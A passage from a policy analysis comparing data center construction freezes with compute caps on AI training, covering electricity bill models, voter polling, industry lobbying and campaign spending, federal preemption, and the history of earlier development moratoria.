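In the first scenario, 68 percent of the rise comes from higher wholesale prices and 32 percent from charges for new transmission. In July, 78 percent of voters told Americans for Responsible Innovation that companies should pay for grid upgrades, but in Texas, households would still pay about 1.12 cents more even if data centers paid for all the new lines. Building power plants beside the data centers would cut the increase by 44 percent.

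A construction freeze would also hold down household costs less than its supporters might expect. In the model, building all the announced data centers would raise the wholesale part of those costs by 1.12 cents, and building only a quarter of them would raise it by 0.67 cents. Stopping three-quarters of the projects would therefore prevent only about 40 percent of the wholesale increase.

### What freeze advocates reply

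The AI Now Institute argues that a data center can raise bills for every customer in a utility's region, so a deal with the host town leaves out most of the people who pay the higher bills. In *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, the institute says a statewide freeze would give regulators time to assess the risks and write rules that protect everyone. It cites Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group that wants a statewide freeze on the largest data centers used for AI.

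Freeze advocates also doubt that all the new power will be needed. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls much of the projected demand still "semi-speculative" and expects it to drop sharply if the AI boom ends. Customers could then have to pay for plants and lines that no data center uses. Hsie and Whittaker share this worry and point to an Ohio rule that requires large data centers to pay for 85 percent of their estimated power demand even if they don't use it. A company that asked for 100 megawatts and used 30 would still pay for 85.

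Increasing the power supply with new nuclear reactors could raise bills for years before lowering them. The reactors are unlikely to deliver much electricity before 2035, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and utilities can raise rates while they are still building them.

The AI Now Institute has also called the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify its energy needs. Companies benefit from the agenda, but that doesn't make it wrong. The Texas results suggest that building power plants in the right places would help households considerably. The concern about timing is more persuasive. A state could combine the two approaches by halting new connections until enough plants and lines are ready.

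A freeze like that would end once power was plentiful, and the freezes that Pallone and Warnock have proposed might too. The freeze in the Sanders bill would continue, because cheaper power alone would not meet its conditions on AI safety and jobs.

### How offers do in polls

Most polls that test an offer come from groups with a position on data centers. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, report the results. The Rainey Center, a policy group whose analysis recommends ways to win support for data centers, surveyed 1,010 voters in May. Third Way opposes a freeze, and its March poll of 1,000 voters appears in Becker and Sagatelova (2026), in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*

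| Poll | What voters considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | Build, but protect consumers and make companies pay | Net +44 |
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | Slow or stop construction | Net +4 |
| Becker and Sagatelova, March | Build, with communities reimbursed for water and electricity | 43% support, 41% oppose |
| Rainey Center, May | Companies generate their own electricity | 56% support, 14% oppose |
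| Americans for Responsible Innovation, July | A project that discloses its power use, pays for its electrical infrastructure and goes through public review | 58% allow, 24% stop |

A net score is the share of people who reacted favorably minus the share who reacted unfavorably. Navigator showed people an argument for building data centers and then tested two replies to it. The wording favored the milder reply, which mentioned protection for consumers and the environment and no drawbacks. The other reply, which called for slowing or stopping construction, included a complaint about making "tech billionaires even richer," but slightly more people still reacted favorably than unfavorably. Navigator also ran the poll before most of the rise in opposition, when 36 percent supported a local data center and 32 percent opposed one.

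Third Way concluded that a national freeze had little support outside Washington, but the results it published measure whether people thought a freeze would lower electricity prices, not whether they supported one. Forty-eight percent thought a temporary freeze would lower prices, while 61 percent thought making technology companies pay would do so. A ban ranked 15th of 17 ideas for cutting electricity costs.

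Voters seem to prefer making companies pay over building power plants. The most direct test of the abundance position is Morning Consult's June question, which gave a choice between halting construction and adding more construction and more power. Both Republicans and Democrats preferred the halt, according to RealClearPolling. The supply option may have done so much worse than the offers in the table because the question included no protection from higher bills.

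An October poll found that AI companies could soften support for statewide freezes by promising to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage (Chalfant, 2026, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, Semafor).

The Rainey Center also tested a message about water, telling people that modern data centers recycle water and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. In response, 37 percent said this made them more supportive and 6 percent said less, a net shift of 31 points. That does not necessarily mean support rose by 31 points, because a person can become "more supportive" and still be opposed, and people who already liked data centers could give the same answer. The statement also didn't mention the data centers that evaporate large amounts of water on hot days.

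In a campaign, opponents would point that out and say that companies break promises. Voters would also have weeks to forget what the pollster told them. A one-time survey doesn't capture any of this. A better test would give the information to a random half of a sample, let opponents respond, and ask both halves the same question a month later.

Distrust could easily undo the effect of an offer. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) describes an online discussion that Third Way held in June with 100 swing voters. Most were open to data centers if their communities would really receive the promised benefits, but they didn't trust companies or the government to deliver them. A slight majority opposed construction even if developers did it "the right way."

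Some people also object to a data center's location whatever they are offered. Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, found less support for data centers in rural counties with disputed projects than among voters overall, even when the data centers run on clean power. A majority in those counties still supported the clean-powered ones.

### How much would residents want?

The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million. The median rose with income, reaching $50,000 in households earning over $150,000.

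The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, only 4 percent of the price of a $6 billion data center like the one proposed in Wilmington, Ohio. About 17 percent of the sample already supported a local data center, so persuading half of the rest would bring support to nearly 60 percent. But people can name any price in a survey, and they might see a real offer as a bribe. Payments to residents also wouldn't reach the many opponents who live far from any data center.

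Northern Virginia has the longest experience with a less direct kind of payment, in which residents benefit from the taxes data centers pay. Without those taxes, a typical homeowner in Loudoun County would owe about $5,800 more in tax a year, according to figures from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress that Lincicome cites. The data centers' taxes probably also helped pay for a surge in school spending, according to Redfin's *Most Americans Say "Not in My Backyard" to AI Data Centers*.

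Virginians have turned against data centers despite the tax revenue they bring to Loudoun County. In 2023, 69 percent of the state's voters were comfortable with the idea of a data center opening near them, but The Spokesman-Review reports that opinion has since flipped, even in regions far from the main cluster. Those regions get little of Loudoun's tax revenue, so their opposition doesn't show that payments fail to win over the people who receive them. But even where data centers keep property taxes lower than they would otherwise be, residents can't easily see the connection, and a check in the mail might do more to change opinion.

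### Did opposition fall after real offers?

On 4 March 2026, technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover the full cost of the new power plants their data centers need. Seven major companies have signed it, according to Watten and colleagues. Opposition rose over the following months in every poll that repeated its question, including Politico's and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's.

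That doesn't prove the pledge had no effect, because hardly anyone knew about it. In May, only 9 percent of voters told the Rainey Center they had heard of the signing. The pledge is also voluntary and legally unenforceable. Just 15 percent thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding. In September the House passed a much weaker measure, which would have asked states to consider protecting customers from higher bills, but it failed in the Senate.

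In October, President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend," writing that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck." Less than two weeks later, voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX by about 80 percent, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*. The project combined two data centers with a gas plant, but the new power generation did not win voters over, and the plant may have given neighbors another reason to object.

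Ohio's 85 percent rule hasn't prevented a backlash either. Regulators had adopted it by March, yet data centers lost every local vote in the state in November. The rule protects customers from paying for unused capacity, but it doesn't lower bills that are already high, and few voters have probably noticed it.

Pennsylvania has changed its approach more visibly. Gov. Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, first offered developers faster permits, as energy-abundance supporters recommend. By the summer, 76 percent of the state's voters opposed a local data center and 24 percent approved of how Shapiro was handling the issue, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A new state budget required data centers to report their energy and water use every year, starting in 2027, or face fines of $10,000 a day. In August, Shapiro went further with an executive order restricting development,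 which he advertised as the "strictest guardrails in the nation."

A poll taken around the time of that order found that six in ten likely voters opposed building AI data centers in the United States, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). The earlier poll found 76 percent opposed, but it asked about the respondent's community instead of the whole country, so the two results don't show that opposition fell. One Democratic voter called the order "a start" but was still reconsidering her vote for Shapiro.

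Lower bills might still change opinion once people see them. Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs." Lundry also thinks the November votes were about affordability. He cites an OpenAI-funded survey in which 23 percent of voters named higher bills as their main worry about data centers and 15 percent named harm from AI. In the same survey, 28 percent said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote. A rebate would do little about that complaint, but a local vote on each project might help.

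Negative views of AI could also limit how much lower bills reduce opposition. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers than others. The pollster warns that support for data centers "may fall apart just on AI attitudes." If the pollster is right, residents may need larger and larger payments to accept the same building.

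### Could an offer end support for a compute cap?

Cheaper power would not reduce the dangers that lead people to support a compute cap. It would not make large training runs much cheaper either. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier uses about $7 million of electricity, out of a total cost of around $140 million. Extra supply matters more to AI companies than lower prices because it lets them run more chips. A politician could therefore promise voters both plentiful power and a cap on training, whereas a construction freeze conflicts directly with the politics of energy abundance.

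Payments might reduce support for a cap, especially among people who fear for their jobs. Sixty percent of voters told the Rainey Center that AI will destroy jobs, and 19 percent that it will create them. The pollsters tried three counterarguments, such as that unemployment had stayed around 4 percent, but these had little effect, and the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI rose from 57 to 59 percent during the survey. Income support or a share of AI profits might work better than arguments. But someone who fears that people will lose control of AI would still have the same reason to want a cap.

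The closest equivalent to a lower electricity bill would be a credible safety rule. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI lost two-thirds of its support when the alternative was safety rules rather than no regulation. AI companies could try to make that offer by accepting independent tests or government review. It would be harder to judge than an offer on electricity, because a family can check its bill every month but can't tell whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model. Voters could reject a good rule because they distrust the companies, or accept a weak one because it sounds strict.

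## How does industry fight each measure?

In 2026, companies that build data centers advertised jobs and allied with construction unions, while AI investors and laboratories spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would write AI law. Political scientist James Q. Wilson's scheme in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) helps explain why industry fights construction freezes and compute caps differently. Wilson asked whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. People tend to organize only when they have a lot at stake.

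| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Client politics: the winners lobby and hardly anyone objects |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers are organized and the winners need a champion | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

Tax breaks for data centers were a good example of client politics, because a few companies gained a lot and each taxpayer lost a little, until the neighbors organized. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 32 percent of the data center bills in an earlier collection dealt with introducing or increasing incentives, compared with 11 percent of the bills from the 2026 legislative sessions.

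### Who loses from a freeze, and who from a cap?

A construction freeze has many losers. Developers lose projects, landowners lose buyers, construction workers lose jobs, and towns lose tax revenue. Utilities lose a chance to grow, since regulators let them earn a return on what their shareholders invest. If a data center needs $1 billion of new lines and plants, shareholders supply half of it and the allowed return is 10 percent, the utility earns

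$1 billion × 0.5 × 0.10 = $50 million a year.

Neighbors gain from a freeze as noticeably as industry loses, so Wilson's scheme predicts a fight between two organized sides. It also predicts a broad industry side, with members in most towns and an obvious message about jobs and taxes.

A compute cap would cost a handful of laboratories, their investors and their chip suppliers a great deal. Utilities and construction workers would have little reason to object unless the cap reduced demand for new buildings. Any safety benefit would be spread across everyone, including people in other countries. Wilson thought policies like this needed an entrepreneur who could turn a scandal into public pressure, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. The opponents would probably be few, rich and well informed, and would prefer lobbying lawmakers to arguing with voters.

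No cap has come close to passing, so the best available test is how the industry has fought milder AI laws.

### The building trades

Construction unions are the industry's most valuable allies against a freeze, because they have members in every state and long-standing ties to Democrats. In September, several of them joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, its data center operator QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the group will start in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio, and hopes to prevent freezes by helping officials write standards in 2027. Kenneth Cooper, who leads the electrical workers' union, said that "blanket bans" would threaten "good middle-class jobs."

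The alliance's own poll explains why it is offering standards. In Ohio, 67 percent of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but favorable views outnumbered unfavorable ones when the question was about data centers that promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Respondents did not have to decide whether they believed those promises.

Local union leaders and contractors have argued against New York's freeze. Matthew Aracich, who leads Long Island's building trades council, argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026) that such policies ignore the state's existing safeguards. In *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (Thibault, 2026), a building expert said the order "sends a hell of a message."

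Other unions disagree. National Nurses United supports the Sanders freeze, and Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a growing split between blue-collar and white-collar workers. The article argues that construction unions could use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. That would be a reasonable bargain for both groups, but construction unions would have to be willing to delay their own members' work to get it.

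### Where the campaign money went

The largest political spender on AI is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its campaign spending with candidates). It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state ones. It had received about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to federal filings cited in *Revealed* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026), published by the climate news site DeSmog. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

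That sum is slightly less than the $140 million estimated earlier for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. A company that expected a cap to block its next model could easily decide that political spending was the cheaper investment.

| Group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $125.8 million received by 29 October | Light rules and one national AI law |
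| Build American AI | Affiliate of Leading the Future | Says it has $50 million; about $5.1 million in TV ads found | Defend data center construction |
| America Connects | Data Center Coalition, a trade group | Total not public | Defend construction in eight states |
| American Infrastructure Alliance | OpenAI, Blackstone, QTS, SoftBank, building trades | "Multimillion-dollar" | Head off state freezes in 2027 |
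| Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic and others | About $15 million in one House primary | Stronger AI safeguards |

Public First is the main opponent of Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit related to Public First in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines," according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has stipulated that its donations cannot go to elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

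Sledge's analysis of federal records, published in The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. About 42 percent, $21.3 million, went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

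As Wilson's scheme would predict, some of this spending avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad from a Leading the Future affiliate that promoted House candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The ad came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for technology investment to "defeat China." The affiliate spent about $372,000 on the ad, and Gober won the nomination. The omission suggests that the group did not expect voters to share its view of AI regulation.

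Data center companies can't easily avoid talking about data centers. Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* that Build American AI announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin on 31 August. Donnelly and Takver found that the group ordered at least $2.5 million in television ads in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. One ad included the line "But we see something different: electricians, engineers, manufacturers." It credited data centers with over 95,000 jobs in Ohio and did not endorse a candidate.

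The Data Center Coalition has done similar work since 2024 through state groups such as Virginia Connects. Their ads in five states have had nearly 54 million YouTube views, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so campaign filings reveal much less about spending on data centers than about spending on candidates.

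### Did the money work?

Most of the general election results were bad for the industry. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The loss suggests that anger about data centers can hurt candidates whose backers mostly care about AI law, though nobody can show that the nickname decided the race.

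WIRED concluded that Leading the Future hadn't really affected the midterms. Stan cites its report that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Just before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that the groups struggled to turn spending into victories. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

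A super PAC's win-loss record can make it look more or less effective than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that industry super PACs give small sums to candidates who are sure to win, which rewards friends and improves the record. In competitive races, most of the money backed losers. But super PACs may spend more on candidates who are already in trouble, and some of those candidates would have lost anyway because of the national swing to the Democrats.

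The spending could also frighten politicians it never targets. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said a major purpose was "sending a message to other candidates" about supporting stricter rules. At least one Republican, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate.

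DeSmog's analysis measured Build American AI's ad purchases in Ohio, but not whether the ads persuaded anyone. Data centers lost all 21 local votes in the state, so the ads clearly didn't prevent a backlash, though they might have reduced it slightly. They cost only about 20 cents per resident and had to compete with campaign ads attacking data centers. Politico reported that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned the industry in August that the issue could defeat Sen. Jon Husted, who later lost his race.

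### Preemption of state AI laws

Companies can also ask for preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating something. Federal preemption would save AI companies from having to win in fifty state legislatures.

President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An order he signed on 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override a state law this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase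 State AI* (2026) reports that by late November none of these measures was a statute.

The threat of losing in court may be enough to weaken a law in some cases. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a weaker version called floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal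 one. Democrats will control the House from January, so her version has a better chance.

A state compute cap doesn't clearly fall into any of those three areas, because it limits training and doesn't require disclosure. A company could still argue that a cap is effectively a risk rule. A cap would probably survive under Trahan's floor as a more protective law, but it would not survive a broad ban on state AI regulation like the one Leading the Future wants. Congress could still pass a cap itself, and supporters could demand one as a condition of backing a national law.

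Federal preemption of state AI laws is a much smaller threat to construction freezes than to compute caps, because freezes regulate land and buildings. Trump's December 2025 order directed the officials drafting a national AI law not to preempt state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

### Overriding local decisions on data centers

A state can usually take zoning powers away from its towns, and several have done so to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) doubts that states will override towns to get data centers built, because governors are now restricting them too. Even Greg Abbott of Texas, long a supporter, halted approvals for new data centers in early August and later said the companies had "dug their own grave."

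Towns do not always have the power to refuse a data center, however. The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Lawmakers to Weigh Data Center Rules as Local Governments Push* (2026) reports that local leaders in Tennessee complain that state law restricts what they can do, and that the legislature will consider new rules in January.

The federal government is friendlier to the industry. Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent for overriding local zoning. Under that law, a town can still regulate where cell towers go, but it can't ban mobile service altogether or refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could let towns limit noise and require a minimum distance from homes but forbid complete bans, which would end most of the local freezes described earlier.

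Congress hasn't passed such a law, but it has just made building easier. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) sets new federal permitting deadlines for energy and infrastructure projects (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). The president is expected to sign it, since the White House celebrated its passage in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). Fortune called it a major boost to the AI boom (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

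The Senate vote on BAAJA is the industry's best result since the election, and it came within a month of 40 local defeats. Fifteen Democrats voted for the bill, and Hawley was one of only two Republicans who voted against it. Democrats who supported it could say they had been tough on data centers. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that federal regulators would make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Sen. Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, expects this to raise about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than current policy would.

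The bill also divided labor. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the building trades strongly supported it, while unions for dockworkers, flight attendants, nurses and teachers opposed it. The dockworkers objected that the bill would let developers build data centers on public land. Local zoning has less force on federal land, so that provision could weaken freezes in the West, where the federal government owns much of the land.

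### Many council rooms or one governor's desk

Opponents of data centers have won most easily at the local level. In June, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that state bills were struggling while towns and councils were winning. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but state politicians hesitated to follow New York. A lobbyist can't attend every council meeting, and a developer's experts count for less in a room full of voters who know the commissioners.

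The number of council rooms also helps developers, though, because they need only one yes. Suppose a company considers ten suitable counties and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all ten refused would be

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent,

so the company would find a site about nine times in ten. Real councils copy one another, which raises the chance that they all refuse, and few counties have enough spare power. But winning most local fights is not enough to stop construction nationally.

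Lawyers and early access to officials matter in small towns as well as in capitals, and industry has won some of the local fights too. It got an early rezoning in Harwood, and a judge blocked a referendum in Independence, Missouri. Port Washington voted to require public approval of future projects, but OpenAI was still planning a $15 billion data center there in September.

A cap would face the opposite problem, because its opponents have to win at only one stage. California's SB 1047 passed both chambers in 2024. OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Gov. Newsom vetoed it, citing a technical argument about smaller models, and asked AI experts to help develop an alternative. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized the bill. This is consistent with expertise and access mattering more in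 one governor's office than in hundreds of town halls, although Newsom may simply have found the argument convincing.

Governors also stopped or softened freeze bills in Maine and New York, so statewide freezes share much of this weakness. After losing at the state level, supporters of a freeze can still seek town-level freezes. A town could also pass a compute cap if state law allowed it, but a company could avoid the cap by training its model elsewhere.

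### Would the laboratories accept a cap?

Some companies that a cap would affect say they want limits. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable models may become, and Anthropic has offered to help develop the measures. If they meant it, a cap would lose some of its most knowledgeable opponents, and legislators could no longer assume that the whole industry opposed it.

Companies can have selfish reasons for accepting a limit. A laboratory that is already ahead might welcome a cap with licences if it expected to get one and its smaller rivals didn't. It might also like a shared limit because each company could then spend less on competing with the others. Investors in start-ups would lose from the same arrangement, and a chip supplier would sell fewer chips, so most of the companies around the laboratories could oppose a cap even if the laboratories disagreed about it.

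The industry was already divided over SB 1047. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it. The division is larger and better funded in 2026. In the Bores race, the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as the other. But Public First wants tighter regulation, which could mean audits and disclosure without a limit on the size of training runs.

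OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman signed the proposal for limits in November, after helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation. These actions are consistent if he would accept limits that companies set for themselves but wants to avoid limits that states impose. If Congress took up a bill to write OpenAI's proposal into federal law, Leading the Future would have to decide whether to oppose it, which would soon show whether he would accept federal limits too.

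## Which measure survives a change of government?

Most researchers who study why laws last look at who would fight to keep them. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), the political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer argue that a reform is safest when it soon gives an organized group something to defend, weakens the institutions its opponents rely on, and passes by a wide margin. Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, was running within a year of its passage in 1965, and its beneficiaries have protected it ever since. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the end of the agency that had shielded them from competition, so airlines that disliked the change could not go back to that agency for protection.

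A compute cap hurts a few organized companies, while its benefits are scattered across the public. Patashnik and Zelizer worry about laws like this because the public tends to lose interest after they pass, while the companies prepare for the next fight. A construction freeze is somewhat more likely to last because the neighbors of a proposed site care a great deal. But it gives them no payment or service to protect, and many may stop paying attention once the developer leaves.

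Once a law gets through Congress, it is hard to repeal. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* draws on a study of 60 years of congressional bills, in which repeals were less likely to pass than any other type of bill. Drafters of a new law can add favors until a majority agrees, but a repeal offers only a return to the old policy. The risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years, and when a united party takes over Congress after a long time out of power. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 repealed the national speed limit, which had been adopted to save fuel during the 1970s oil crisis. Both that limit and a compute cap are single numbers that make sense to people only while they remember the danger that prompted them.

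A law can be repealed even when it has defenders. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 sent billions of dollars in clean-energy subsidies to companies, many of them in Republican districts. Ragusa gave it a good chance of surviving, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal its energy credits prematurely. In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that effectively repealed many of them, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute. The Cato Institute observes that the subsidized companies did become a vocal group but could not overcome opponents who had made repeal their top priority. No Republican had voted for the act. A national freeze would hand out nothing, so it would need votes from both parties even more.

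In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff offers a different explanation of why laws last, which is that people stop thinking about them. The study followed more than 800 state policies that had narrowly passed or failed in referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80 percent of those that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time. Policies lasted less reliably if they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage.

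If Freitas-Groff is right, obscurity could help a compute cap survive, since most voters would soon forget it, while heavy press coverage would hurt a construction freeze's chances. But a law is safe only if its opponents forget it too, and a company planning a training run that the cap prohibits will remember the cap.

### Earlier freezes

Governments have frozen other kinds of development before, and several of those freezes outlasted the officials who began them.

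| Freeze | Legal form | Start | Main reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | Clause in yearly spending bills, joined by a presidential order in 1990 | Fiscal year 1982 | Oil spills, coastal tourism | Lapsed in September 2008, after a spike in oil prices |
| Fracking in New York | Governor's order, then an agency decision, then a statute | 2010 | Water and public health | Still in force |
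| Federal coal leasing | Order by the interior secretary | January 2016 | Review of the leasing program | Revoked in March 2017, revived by a court from 2022 to 2024 |
| New reactors in California | Statute | 1976 | No permanent store for nuclear waste | Still in force |
| New reactors in Wisconsin | Statute | 1983 | Waste and cost | Repealed in 2016 |
| Data centers in Singapore | Government decision on land | 2019 | Electricity and land | Replaced by a quota in 2022 |
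| Data centers around Dublin | Grid operator's connection policy | About 2022 | Electricity supply | Replaced by new conditions in December 2025 |

**Offshore drilling.** For 26 years, Congress used a clause in the Interior Department's budget to keep companies from drilling off most of the American coast. The clause barred the department from spending money on leases in listed areas, and it expired with each year's budget. Congress withdrew 8 million acres from leasing in 1988 and 84 million in 1990 (Hagerty, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, 2010). By 2008 the clause covered nearly 86 percent of federal offshore land, according to *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources* (2008).

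The freeze survived changes of party in the White House and both chambers of Congress until high fuel prices ended it. On 18 June 2008, President George W. Bush called for an end to the freeze and said he would keep the separate presidential ban until Congress acted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. He lifted the ban on 14 July without waiting for Congress. Oil had reached $147 a barrel, according to the Institute for Energy Research, which favors drilling. Democrats controlled Congress and had generally been friendlier to the freeze, but they let it lapse on 30 September.

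One part of the freeze survived the price spike. In 2006, Congress had passed a separate law closing waters near Florida until 2022. Congress could end the yearly freeze by leaving out a clause, but it would have had to pass a new law to end the Florida closure early. Florida politicians in both parties also opposed drilling near their beaches, so the legal form doesn't fully explain why the closure lasted. Still, the Florida case is a strong argument for writing a freeze into a lasting statute.

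**Fracking in New York.** New York made a temporary freeze permanent in steps. The law firm Knauf Shaw gives the dates in *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York*. In 2010, a governor's order temporarily stopped high-volume hydraulic fracturing, which extracts gas by forcing water and chemicals into rock. The next governor, Andrew Cuomo, extended the freeze in 2011 and announced a permanent ban in December 2014, after a state review found risks to public health. The state's environmental agency formally adopted the ban in June 2015.

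Supporters still wanted a statute. When Senator Metzger proposed one in 2019, her cosponsor Liz Krueger warned that "what one chief executive decides can be quickly overturned by his successor" (Metzger, 2019, *Senator Metzger Introduces Legislation to Codify New York's Fracking Ban*). The legislature included the ban in the 2020 budget. Democrats held the governorship throughout, so no governor opposed to the ban took office during the decade when it was most vulnerable.

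Even this ban has needed revision. The statute forbids fracturing that uses at least 300,000 gallons of water per well, and companies have looked for methods that use something else. The 2020 law also halted applications to use propane gel, and in 2024 the state banned fracturing with carbon dioxide after a company proposed it. Similarly, a developer facing a limit on 50-megawatt data centers could build several smaller ones.

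The federal coal freeze shows how quickly a new government can undo an order that was never written into law. Interior Secretary Sally Jewell stopped most new coal leasing on federal land in January 2016, pending an environmental review. Her successor under President Trump, Ryan Zinke, revoked the order on 29 March 2017, less than ten weeks after the inauguration (Bureau of Land Management, *Rescission and Termination of the Environmental Impact Statement*, 2025).

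President Biden's interior secretary, Deb Haaland, canceled Zinke's order in 2021 but did not restore the freeze. A federal judge restored it in August 2022, and an appeals court threw out that ruling in February 2024. The freeze was in force for less than three of the nine years before the government formally closed the matter in 2025. Even a sympathetic successor may not restore a canceled freeze, because doing so would start a new political dispute.

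California's 1976 law forbids new nuclear reactors until the federal government has a permanent place to store used fuel, which it still doesn't have. The state can't meet this condition by itself, so the freeze has lasted half a century without a renewal vote. In August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to study partly lifting the freeze (Penn 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). Lawmakers now worry less about waste and more about getting enough clean electricity.

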